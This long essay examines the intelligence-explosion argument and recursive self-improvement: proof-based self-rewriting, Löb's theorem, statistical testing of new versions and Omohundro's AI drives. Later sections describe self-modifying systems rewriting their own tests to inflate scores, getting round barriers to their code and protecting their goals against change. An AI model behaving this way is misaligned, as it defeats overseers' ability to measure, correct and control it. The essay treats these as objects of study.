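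He offers little evidence for it. He says that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person is relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two objections. First, a single case from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, can't show that returns hold up through dozens of later generations. Second, the example conflates intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and never designed a computer.

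The AI researcher Toby Walsh raised a similar difficulty in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), where he distinguished being good at a task from being good at improving one's ability to do it. Chalmers had already given a good answer. He wrote that the argument needs only some capacity that amplifies itself, not general intelligence. Programming ability might be one. If better programmers can build still better programmers, that ability will explode, and other abilities will increase to the extent that they correlate with it.

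This answer is stronger now that developers train and test models directly on programming and AI research, because it no longer has to assume that general intelligence will carry over to AI design. How much other abilities would improve remains an open question. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers, and that performance may plateau where answers can't be checked. An explosion in programming ability could therefore happen without a comparable improvement in judgement about people or politics.

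Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offers evidence from evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, yet those of human ancestors kept growing for millions of years. Yudkowsky infers that extra brain brought increasing returns over that period, presumably as the brain's "software" improved. This is better evidence than the example of one brilliant mathematician, because it covers a wide range of brain sizes. But the returns were in survival and offspring, and they may be a poor guide to the returns in designing neural networks.

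At Berkeley, Chalmers heard a teacher in the audience parody Good's argument by proposing a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would then unquestionably be a teaching explosion. This argument has the same form as Good's, but hardly anyone would accept it. Chalmers suggests that people may not know how to train a superteacher, and that the limits of the pupils' brains would bring diminishing returns. The second obstacle may not apply to an AI, which can have more memory and a new architecture. But that is a fact about computers, so the argument needs it as an additional premise.

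Whether gains in intelligence are proportionate also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He restricts it to scales that match intuitive judgements, though it is hard to judge intuitively what 10 per cent more intelligence would be. But he doesn't need the thesis to hold for ever or for every kind of machine. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, he needs only one family of systems that gains 10 per cent per generation for forty-nine generations.

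### Bostrom's fraction

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once a system does most of the work of improving itself, its optimisation power rises with its intelligence, so whether improvement accelerates depends on how recalcitrance changes.

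For illustration, let a system's yearly effort equal its level of intelligence, and let recalcitrance be 10 when that level is 100. The system then gains 10 points a year. By the time it reaches level 200, any of these could have happened:

| Recalcitrance by level 200 | Yearly gain at level 100 | Yearly gain at level 200 | Pattern of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still 10 | 10 | 20 | Exponential |
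| Doubled to 20 | 10 | 10 | Steady |
| Halved to 5 | 10 | 40 | Faster than exponential |

Bostrom's most dramatic model assumes falling recalcitrance. In it, according to Thorstad, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom justified the assumption by supposing that computer systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that capacity here means hardware, which is different from intelligence, and that the research effort behind each doubling of hardware rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

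*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) shows that if recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, growth settles to a steady rate and there is no explosion. Benthall adds that Bostrom never mentions this possibility. That is a little harsh, since Bostrom conceded that improvements to brain emulations might soon meet diminishing returns. But Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance mostly concern the start of the process: tidying up the first brain emulation, buying more hardware, feeding the system a large library, or finding one missing insight.

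Thorstad doubted that absorbing even the whole Library of Congress would suddenly produce a superintelligence, because humanity already has those books and they have taken it only so far. Training on much of the written record has since given language models a breadth of knowledge that no single reader has, so absorbing text has mattered more than he allowed. This supports Bostrom's claim that content can bring large gains with little effort. But a system can absorb the existing record only once, so the gain doesn't show that recalcitrance stays low afterwards.

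### One system or a whole economy

Good and Chalmers describe a line of machines, each building the next, and say little about the rest of the world. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky spent several weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for, arguing over whether this is realistic.

Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project might pass a critical point, as a nuclear pile does when each fission sets off more than one other. After that, each improvement to the system's own thinking would lead to further improvements, and the project could overtake the rest of the world in weeks or less. Hanson expected AI to advance through many modest innovations, which firms would buy, copy and steal from one another. To overtake the rest, a single system would have to improve everything it depended on faster than all the others combined improved theirs. He observed that the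 arrival of farming and of industry each sped up growth enormously without letting one village or factory take over the world.

Hanson thought the next such transition might bring an economy that doubled in months or even weeks, so the two men disagreed mainly about where the feedback happens. If Hanson is right, one system's ability to reprogram itself accounts for only a small part of its improvement, because most of the chips, tools, data and ideas come from elsewhere.

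Hanson also told Chalmers that the conclusion of his argument was too weak to be significant, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that a gain of three IQ points a decade comes to 90 points in three centuries, which might make people more intelligent than anyone today but wouldn't put them as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

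The record up to 2026 fits Hanson's account better. The leading systems come from companies with large staffs, outside suppliers and enormous purchases of chips, and agents work alongside people to develop the next model. In a 2017 reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero in support of his view, because one self-contained program had surpassed everything that generations of human players had worked out about Go. He also noted that the program was nothing like a seed AI. By then he regarded self-improvement as only one part of the broader question of how a system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation.

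The two accounts become harder to separate if one company can run a million AI researchers, since it would then have something like an economy inside it. People disagree about how well copies would substitute for a varied research community. *Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author, defends the explosion hypothesis. In an online discussion of the paper, the co-author imagined duplicating Ava, a talented engineer at a top laboratory. Each copy would be as good as Ava, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for weaker candidates. A critic replied that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots. Both could be right at different scales, since the first few copies probably add nearly a full researcher's work each and the ten-thousandth probably adds less.

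### Intelligence cut off from the world

François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, argues in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence always belongs to a wider system of body, surroundings, tools and culture, so improving the brain by itself achieves little. He compares this to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing the rest of the line. The objection bears on the third premise because it implies that a more intelligent machine wouldn't be a proportionately better designer.

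Part of Chollet's case rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist. MIRI's reply uses the example of a coin with unknown bias. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads by adding one to the number of heads so far and dividing by the number of tosses plus two. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule can learn any fixed bias, so it is more general than one that always guesses 73 per cent. A person is more general still, and will notice if heads and tails alternate. None of these methods helps in a world without patterns, but the actual world has patterns. The reply succeeds, and the spread of general-purpose models since 2017 has also weakened Chollet's observation that every AI is extremely specialised.

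Chollet also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. This is weak evidence about machines. As the reply notes, human brains are much the same size and run at much the same speed, and no human, however gifted, could have reinvented Go alone and beaten the masters in three days.

François Chollet's strongest argument is that AI is built by a whole civilisation, with books, computers and the work of many people, so a machine somewhat cleverer than one person still couldn't design its successor alone. This is a weakness in Good's argument, which compares the machine with "any man". Yudkowsky's reply cites a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people who coordinated online. The example shows that human minds combine inefficiently, so a machine wouldn't need a thousand times one person's brainpower to match a thousand people. But building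 AI, unlike playing chess, requires laboratories and supply chains. Progress since 2017 hasn't removed Chollet's objection, since AI systems still draw on outside chips, data and human work.

Finally, Chollet claims that systems with feedback, including science, improve only linearly in practice because bottlenecks appear. Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite shortages. His example refutes the general claim but doesn't establish an intelligence explosion, because the world economy has also had a growing population and more capital, and its growth rate hasn't kept rising in recent decades.

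Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simulation to quantify the argument about surroundings. Agents look for improvements by testing one hypothesis at a time. Intelligence is the probability that an agent picks the best available hypothesis instead of a random one, and a test takes the same time for every agent. An agent that always picks the best hypothesis can therefore be at most ten times as fast as one that does so a tenth of the time. When each test took a hundred times longer, as Luuk assumed for physical experiments, even the agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish instead of 9.4.

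The tenfold ceiling comes from Luuk's definition of intelligence as a probability, which can't exceed one. His agents can't think of a hypothesis that isn't already in the pool, invent a quicker test or run fifty tests at once, but a superintelligence might do all three. The waiting time is the more convincing part of his argument, though it matters less for AI research than for biology or materials science. Luuk acknowledges that trial and error is much faster where everything is digital.

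Benthall's main objection is narrower and is aimed directly at self-modification. Becoming more intelligent, he argues, partly means becoming better at prediction, so he asks how much an agent could improve its predictions by changing only itself. He finds four things it could try to improve:

- Accuracy: it can carry out the calculations of statistical inference more exactly, but it can't do better than exactly right.
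- Speed: it can find faster algorithms, up to the limit of its hardware.
- Starting assumptions: it has no intelligent way to improve the beliefs it held before seeing any data, since only data could show which were wrong.
- Data: better data has no fixed limit, but the agent has to get it from the world.

Benthall concludes that an agent sealed off from new hardware and new data would soon stop improving. Such an agent would stop eventually, but the limits he describes don't establish how soon. A system might run a thousand times slower than its hardware allows, which would leave it a lot of room to improve. If so, the objection is little help in predicting the next few years. The point about data is harder to answer. AlphaGo Zero could generate its own data because the rules of Go fully describe the world it had to predict. No complete set of rules exists for medicine or diplomacy, so a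 system has to observe them to predict them better.

### How much growth the argument must assume

Thorstad's broadest objection concerns the burden of proof. He attacks the hypothesis that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. Few things grow like that for long, so he thinks the hypothesis deserves a low probability until someone produces strong evidence for it. He also gives reasons to expect a slowdown: good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process, and physical limits eventually constrain growth.

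He gives world population as a warning. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model fitted the accelerating trend closely and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The population is now, in 2026, a little over 8 billion.

Thorstad's evidence from AI is weaker. He notes that the number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, yet few would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites findings that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. But chess skill is usually measured in Elo points, which Ord explains are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. The same steady progress is therefore linear in points and exponential in odds, and neither description is obviously the right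 one. This is as much a problem for Chalmers as for Thorstad, because whether gains stay proportionate also depends on the scale.

*Rebooting the singularity* replies to Thorstad partly by defending a weaker hypothesis, which it argues is nearly as worrying for safety as the strong one and supported by far better arguments. This seems right as a matter of policy. A hundredfold improvement that then stopped would be consistent with Thorstad's claim that growth doesn't last, and it would still be the most important event in the history of technology. The reply for MIRI makes the same point by comparison with a supernova, which is hot enough without being infinitely hot. But a process with a ceiling might stop early. Ord lists several ceilings well below the limits of intelligence itself, including the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data can support.

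AI systems now contribute to AI research, so Thorstad can no longer count the hypothesis's starting point as a reason to think it improbable. This doesn't affect his central objection, because a few years of fast progress can't show that the returns will last through many more generations.

### From being able to doing

Even if all the growth assumptions are true, a machine that could build a better one might not do so. Chalmers calls the things that could prevent it defeaters. He separates them from structural obstacles, such as diminishing returns, and from the possibility that the rapidly growing ability brings no other important ability with it. Some defeaters are situational, such as a war or other disaster that stops the work, or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational. People might decide against building such systems or forbid it, and the systems might not want successors,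 perhaps because their designers made them that way or because they saw that successors would be against their interests.

Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. He grants that a single AI+ that strongly valued building greater ones might be enough to overcome them if it came first, but if others already existed, they might hold it back. He once asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about human prevention, and they agreed that the United States wouldn't try to stop the research, because a foreign power might then get there first.

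The argument therefore needs much more than a machine that can change its own program. A system could have complete access to its code and weights and still lack any of the following:

1. It can tell better from worse. Suppose each change makes a system either 10 per cent better or 10 per cent worse. If it keeps changes at random, it declines by about half a per cent a round. If it chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time, it gains about 1.5 per cent a round, far short of the 10 per cent it would gain with perfect judgement.
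2. Something directs it to improve. This could be a goal of its own, an instruction from its operators or a training process that rewards improvement. Without one of these, the power to reprogram may go unused, or the system may use it for something else, such as making itself cheaper to run.
3. Returns stay high enough. Each gain has to make the next one possible without the gains shrinking too fast, and this has to last long enough to cover the distance to superintelligence.
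4. Inputs and time allow it. The system needs chips, energy, data and often the results of experiments, and each round has to be short. At 10 per cent a generation, a hundredfold improvement takes forty-nine generations. That is about a year if a generation lasts a week, and about half a century if it lasts a year.

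## Whether a system can tell that its new version is better

A self-rewriting system needs a way to tell improvements from damage. The system or its operators can try to prove beforehand that a rewrite is an improvement, or they can run the new version and see how it performs. Theorists started with proof because it seemed to offer certainty.

### Rewriting only on proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referring formulas inspired it. It works as follows:

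1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. It also has a set of axioms, the assumptions from which its proofs start. These describe its hardware, its initial code, its surroundings and its utility function, a formula that scores how well things go for it.
2. While the solver works, the searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove theorems about them. It can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording an observation of the machine's own state, so an invalid step can't get in.
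3. The searcher is looking for a proof of one kind of statement, the target theorem: switching to the new program now gives higher expected utility than carrying on with the present one.
4. If it finds a proof in time to act on it, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, the proof searcher included.

Keeping the present program includes continuing to search for better rewrites, so a proof that switching is better than keeping it also proves that switching is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal given its axioms and utility function, provided the axioms are consistent. The machine can't accept a small gain that blocks a larger one it could have expected to find. He adds that the proof also accounts for all later rewrites, so the machine doesn't need a second checker to check the first.

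Some of these proofs are easy. If an edit takes seconds and doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, it will clearly save more time over a long life than it took to make. Schmidhuber thinks limited rewrites will often be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, an agent's fridge is empty at 8 pm and the shops close at 8.30. The agent can prove that it should leave now without working out the best route.

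It is much harder to prove anything about the changes that matter most in AI. To prove that a new training method will make a neural network a better scientist, the machine would need axioms describing the data, the effect of training on billions of weights, and the parts of the world that the science is about. Nobody has such axioms. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can use the ordinary axioms of probability to reason about an uncertain world, but its conclusions will be only as good as the model of the world it started with.

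Finding the proof also takes a lot of computation. The initial searcher runs through possible proof-writing programs and gives each a share of time that falls steeply with its length. Suppose these programs draw on 50 instructions, and the one that finds the proof runs for a million steps. If it is 10 instructions long, the search takes roughly 10²³ steps, which a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would finish in about 27 hours. If it is 20 instructions long, the same computer would need about 300 trillion years. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher is optimal, but only in a technical sense that ignores any slowdown that stays constant as problems get harder, however large it is. The machine could switch to a faster searcher, but it would first have to use the slow one to find a proof that justifies the switch. Yampolskiy considers this kind of search infeasible in practice.

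Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore any improvement whose value can't be proved. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this because he thinks humans couldn't do much in such cases either. But humans can experiment, and most advances in machine learning came from people who tried something and found that it worked, often years before anyone could explain why.

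### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

A deeper problem arises when the new version also acts on proofs. Logicians say that a system trusts itself about a statement if it can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true". According to Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, a consistent system capable of basic arithmetic can trust itself only about statements it can already prove. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

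Let A be the statement "this rewrite is safe", and suppose the system accepts that if it can prove A, then A is true. Logicians can construct a sentence, L, equivalent to "if L is provable, then A".

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of A.
2. So if L is provable, A is provable. Since the system trusts itself about A, it concludes that if L is provable, A is true.
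3. That conclusion is L itself, so the system has now proved L.
4. L is therefore provable, and A follows.

None of these steps used any information about the rewrite, so a system that trusted itself about every statement could prove any rewrite safe, including a disastrous one.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied this to an AI that builds a successor. Suppose the parent takes only actions it has proved safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same proof system. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that the successor will take only actions it has proved safe. But the parent needs to prove that those actions will be safe. This requires inferring that an action is safe from the fact that the parent's own proof system can prove it safe, and Löb's theorem allows that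 inference only for actions the parent has already proved safe itself.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) adopt Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement that a parent system must be able to trust a successor whose choices it can't predict. If the parent worked through everything the successor might do, it would gain little from building one. A Gödel machine that replaced its proof searcher would also have to trust choices it couldn't predict, because its proof would have to cover rewrites that the new searcher had yet to find.

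*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives an example that doesn't involve a cleverer successor. A machine builds an assistant to prove theorems for it, using the same proof system. The assistant reports that it has proved the condition under which the machine may act. The machine can't act on this report and has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already predict the result.

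The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for the same reason, and constructs two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest fix is to let the machine act when it has proved either that an action is safe or that a proof of its safety exists. Weaver shows that this solves the problem of the assistant but fails in other cases. For example, the machine might prove that each action in an infinite sequence can be proved safe, yet be unable to prove that all of them are safe. This is a serious limitation for a machine building a successor that may go on acting indefinitely.

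Another solution is to give the successor a weaker proof system, which the parent can prove reliable. The parent might have ten extra axioms, each stating that the system below it is reliable, and pass on nine. After ten generations none would be left. Starting with infinitely many doesn't help, because any such descending series ends after finitely many steps. Each generation would also be able to prove less than its parent, even though the goal is to build better machines.

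Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for a parent to trust successors of equal strength, but both are strange. In one construction, the system's axioms imply that standard set theory is contradictory, which hardly any mathematician believes. In the other, each guarantee of safety covers an unspecified number of further steps, and a successor's guarantee covers one fewer than its parent's. People outside the system can see that this number can be arbitrarily large, but the system can't prove that it is above zero.

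Weaver's own solution replaces truth with "assertibility", meaning that a statement has a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and it is consistent if the arithmetic it starts from is sound. But it gives up the general rule that whatever is assertible is true, and it can't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

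The most promising approach gives up certainty. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain agents that reason this way would have no incentive to modify themselves. The first agent chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. If results depend only on what the agent does, and not on how it thinks, no plan that involves self-modification can beat the best plan that doesn't. But no realistic agent could plan all its responses in advance. For an agent that makes one choice at a time, their first proof must also assume that its separate choices fit together well, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

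These results concern whether an agent would keep its present way of deciding, not whether it could recognise a better one. The proofs treat a self-modifying agent as equivalent to an unmodified one that behaves the same way, but real systems would mostly rewrite themselves to do things they can't yet do.

Still, probabilistic reasoning seems to remove the logical obstacle. A researcher commenting on the forum post *Seeking Collaborators* had lost interest in proof-based approaches for this reason. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes a system that makes estimates and revises them as it meets new arguments. Such a system could plausibly trust itself, because evidence that a good argument exists could change its estimate before anyone produced the argument. It could still be wrong, as any engineer approving a new design could be.

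### What Rice's theorem rules out

According to Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, take any program P and build a program Q that first runs P and then, if P finishes, behaves like an excellent AI. Q is excellent only if P finishes. A checker that could tell whether any given program is excellent could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

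To improve itself, a system only has to find some rewrites that it can judge, and it can write them so that they are easy to check. A checker that can return "can't tell" as well as "better" or "worse" need never be wrong. If the system rejects every rewrite marked "can't tell", it will lose some good ones but can still improve. Yampolskiy lists the difficulty of judging new versions among the obstacles to self-improvement, because a system searching through arbitrary programs would have to test whether each was more intelligent. He accepts that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem.

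Rice's theorem also depends on programs that may run forever. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses it to prove that no evaluator can always tell whether a rewrite is an improvement, then avoids this limit by judging only what a program does within a fixed number of steps. The question can then always be answered in principle, although finding the answer may be impractical. A program that takes 300 yes-or-no inputs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible input combinations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A checker can't try them all, so it has to reason about the code or test a sample.

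### Testing instead of proving

AI developers test new models and rarely prove anything about them. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, likewise uses coding tests where Schmidhuber's design requires proofs. Testing avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem because nobody has to prove that the new version reasons soundly. But the noise in test results is large compared with the gain from a typical small rewrite.

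Suppose an AI has a 50 per cent chance of success on each of 500 tasks. Its score will vary by chance, with a standard error (the typical size of this variation) of about 2.2 percentage points. If two versions are tested independently, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so an apparent gain of 3 points could easily be luck. A common convention is to accept a difference only when it exceeds two standard errors. Each version would have to attempt about 20,000 tasks for an observed 1-point gain to reach that threshold, and a true 1-point gain would still miss it about half the time. Detecting a true 1-point gain 80 per cent of the time would take about 40,000 tasks per version.

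Halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks needed. A gain of a tenth of a point would take two million tasks to reach two standard errors. So if improvements get smaller as a system matures, each one takes more tasks to confirm than the last, even if it is no harder to find.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. If their results differ on only 10 per cent of the tasks, about 4,000 are enough for a 1-point gain to reach the threshold. Tests can also run in parallel. If two versions each attempt 20,000 tasks, and each attempt takes ten minutes, one machine would need 278 days, but a thousand machines would finish in under seven hours. A company with many chips can therefore test small changes that a single program on one computer could not.

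A system that tests many rewrites and keeps the best can also mistake luck for improvement. Suppose it tests 100 rewrites on the 500 tasks and none of them makes any difference. The luckiest will still appear, on average, to beat the original by about 5.6 points. Testing that rewrite again on new tasks would correct this. A system that skips this step can record steady progress for months without improving.

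Rare damage is harder to detect than a lack of progress. If each rewrite carries a 1 per cent chance of damage that the tests miss, the chance of getting through 100 rewrites without any such damage is only 37 per cent. The risk per rewrite would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 to raise that chance to 99 per cent. Testing for faults this rare takes many tasks. Developers would need to see about 30,000 in a row without a fault to be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000. Yampolskiy compares such errors to mutations that build up over generations. He worries that they might eventually damage the system's ability to judge its successors, so that it starts approving bad ones.

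The tests may also measure the wrong thing. Recursive self-improvement depends on how good a version is at producing better versions, and Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a coding agent's benchmark score is a poor guide to this ability. An agent that scores slightly lower might have much better descendants. Measuring the ability directly means waiting for those descendants, which makes each test longer. Schmidhuber describes the extreme case, in which a system's success depends on its whole lifetime. Fully testing one program would use up that lifetime, so the system could never try a second. This was one of his reasons for preferring proofs.

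Yampolskiy also doubts that a system could test for intelligence above its own level. This is less of a problem than it seems, because many answers are much easier to check than to find. Multiplying two large primes takes a moment, while recovering them from their product can take years, so a weak program can check the work of a much stronger one. The old version can also test the new one by playing chess against it. Without such a check, as with advice on a one-off political decision, the old version may be unable to tell a better answer from a more persuasive one.

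A system that can rewrite everything can also rewrite its tests, and making them easier may be the simplest way to raise its score. Zhang and colleagues prove that no part of a fully self-modifying program, including its evaluator, is safe from the program's own changes. They conclude that any rule that must hold unconditionally has to be enforced from outside, by hardware or an institution that the program can't alter. A test needs the same outside protection if its results are to remain meaningful after many rewrites.

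### Yampolskiy's limits

Yampolskiy collected many other arguments that self-improvement must stop or stall. Some rest on limits that are real but distant, or that affect only particular tasks. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do, but Yampolskiy thinks present systems are probably very far from the upper bounds on computation. Some problems have no general solution at any level of intelligence.

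He also offers an informal proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible, but it uses "can't solve" in two senses. If a program can't solve a problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it, he argues that the rewrite was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. The same argument would prove that no child can learn algebra, because it starts with what the program can't do as it stands and then treats this as what it could never do, even after changing.

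Matt Mahoney considered a program that repeatedly rewrites itself with no outside input. The original program and the number one million are enough to specify its millionth version exactly, because running the process that many times will produce it. The number takes about 20 binary digits to write, so by this measure a million rewrites have added almost no information. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge.

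This result is correct only for systems that take in no outside data, and information in this sense is different from ability. A very short program could play perfect chess by searching every possible line of play, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe to choose a move. If it rewrote itself into a program that chose nearly as good moves in one second each, Mahoney's measure would show hardly any gain.

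A system might also be limited by how well it can understand itself. Yampolskiy observes that a squirrel can't understand how its own brain works, and suggests that a system's complexity may grow faster than its ability to understand. He adds that a system would need all its memory to model itself, leaving no room to record the result. That would rule out a complete simulation inside the system's own memory, but the system can run a copy on another computer and watch what it does. It can also study one component at a time, as engineers do with machines that no single person fully understands.

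Yampolskiy's "RSI Convergence Theory" predicts that if intelligence has an upper limit, different self-improving systems will all reach it, then shorten their code to run faster, and so arrive at the same smallest program. He expects this program to be a practical approximation of AIXI, and concludes that a single decision-maker would control everything. He allows that systems might not converge if intelligence has no limit, if several smallest programs exist, or if the systems are optimised for different environments.

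The theory has other problems. The shortest program is often slow, as the chess example shows, so a system seeking speed may choose longer code. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job, so a system might be unable to tell whether it had found it. Finally, identical programs can still work against each other, since two companies running the same software with different instructions would not become one decision-maker.

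### A threshold of introspection

Zhang and colleagues suggested in July 2026 that self-improvement compounds only above a critical level of introspection, meaning a system's capacity to simulate and assess its own operation. Below that level, errors would accumulate and progress would level off or reverse. They took the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that machines below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves.

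Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine carries a description of itself, which it follows to build its offspring and also copies into them. Zhang and colleagues apply the same plan to software, where a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own source code. Their program reads its code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and produces a modified version, which repeats the process.

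Zhang and colleagues prove that a program containing a description of itself can eventually turn itself into any other program. They also prove a converse, that a self-contained program able to make any chosen change to itself must contain such a description. But the first proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, and the program works through all the possibilities. This shows how much the program could change but gives no reason to expect it to improve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee gains, and they present the threshold as a conjecture.

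The converse applies only to a program that receives no copy of its code from outside, and AI developers can give an agent its code. Zhang and colleagues reply that such an agent isn't fully autonomous, which is fair, but a system can improve rapidly without that autonomy. The formal requirement also has little to do with intelligence, since a small program could meet it and a language model that writes excellent research code might not.

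Their review of present language models is more useful than the threshold. It finds that models have partial knowledge of what they can and can't do, but that they are unreliable at finding their own errors and that reflection sometimes reinforces a mistake. Studies conflict on whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than an outside observer can. Models are therefore bad at judging their own rewrites without other evidence, though external tests can make up for much of this.

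### What stops progress and what slows it

Löb's theorem stops a system only if its designers require it to prove its successors reliable. A designer might require this for safety, but would then have to accept one of the compromises described above. For systems that rely on testing, most of the remaining limits mean that each round needs more tasks, more chips or more time.

Unnoticed damage can slow a system's improvement or reverse it, depending on how large the damage is. Suppose each rewrite makes a system 1 per cent better, except for a 1 per cent chance that it does hidden damage instead. Without any damage, 100 rewrites would make the system 2.7 times as good. If each instance of damage halves the system's ability, the typical gain over 100 rewrites falls to about 34 per cent. If it removes 70 per cent of the system's ability, the system typically ends up about 20 per cent worse than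 it began. If old versions are kept, anyone who notices the damage can restore the last good version and lose only the work done since then, so the delay depends mainly on how long the fault stays hidden.

The time it takes to tell whether a new version is better varies enormously between kinds of work. A system could test a rewrite of its chess play overnight. If it rewrote the way it gives advice on pensions, decades might pass before anyone could tell whether the advice had improved.

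## Whether a system would choose to change itself

A system that could recognise a better version of itself might still have no reason to become it. Writers on this question often speak of what an AI wants or fears, without necessarily meaning that it has feelings. In this usage, a system wants an outcome if it reliably chooses the actions it predicts will bring that outcome about.

### Reasons to improve and reasons to stay the same

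In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would tend to improve themselves and to protect their goals from change. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his ten-minute presentation of the paper, Omohundro gave the example of a system whose only goal is to win chess games. He explained that switching to a more efficient algorithm would help such a system for the rest of its existence, and few other actions have such lasting benefits. The goal doesn't have to mention self-improvement, and the same reasoning applies to a system that cures diseases or makes paper clips.

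The system also has a reason to keep its goal. If an edit made it prefer draughts to chess, it would win fewer chess games, so the edit would be a mistake by its present standards. Omohundro gives the example of a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books.

In "The Basic AI Drives", Stephen Omohundro argued that it was hopeless to try to stop advanced AI systems from improving themselves. If designers denied a system access to its code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they made it averse to changing itself, it might build a separate program to do the forbidden computations. But this second workaround depends on the aversion being narrow, because a system equally averse to building helpers and successors would have no reason to look for it.

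Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the rule that systems protect their goals. A goal might refer to itself, as when a system aims for its stored goal to have the value zero. A goal might take up so much memory that the system deletes parts it doesn't expect to need. Or a system might give itself a lasting desire to retaliate and show this to its rivals, because a threat deters more when the system would carry it out. Only the last seems likely to matter in practice.

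The two drives conflict when an upgrade might alter the goal. Omohundro expected systems to study themselves closely before making any change, because a subtle shift in the goal would spoil everything that came after it. But some risk would be worth taking. Suppose an upgrade doubles what a system can achieve but has a probability *p* of leaving it with a goal that is worthless by its present standards. Upgrading is worth 2(1 − *p*) on average and staying the same is worth 1, so the system should upgrade if *p* is below 50 per cent. The limit falls to about 9 per cent for a gain of 10 per cent, and to about 1 per cent for a gain of 1 per cent.

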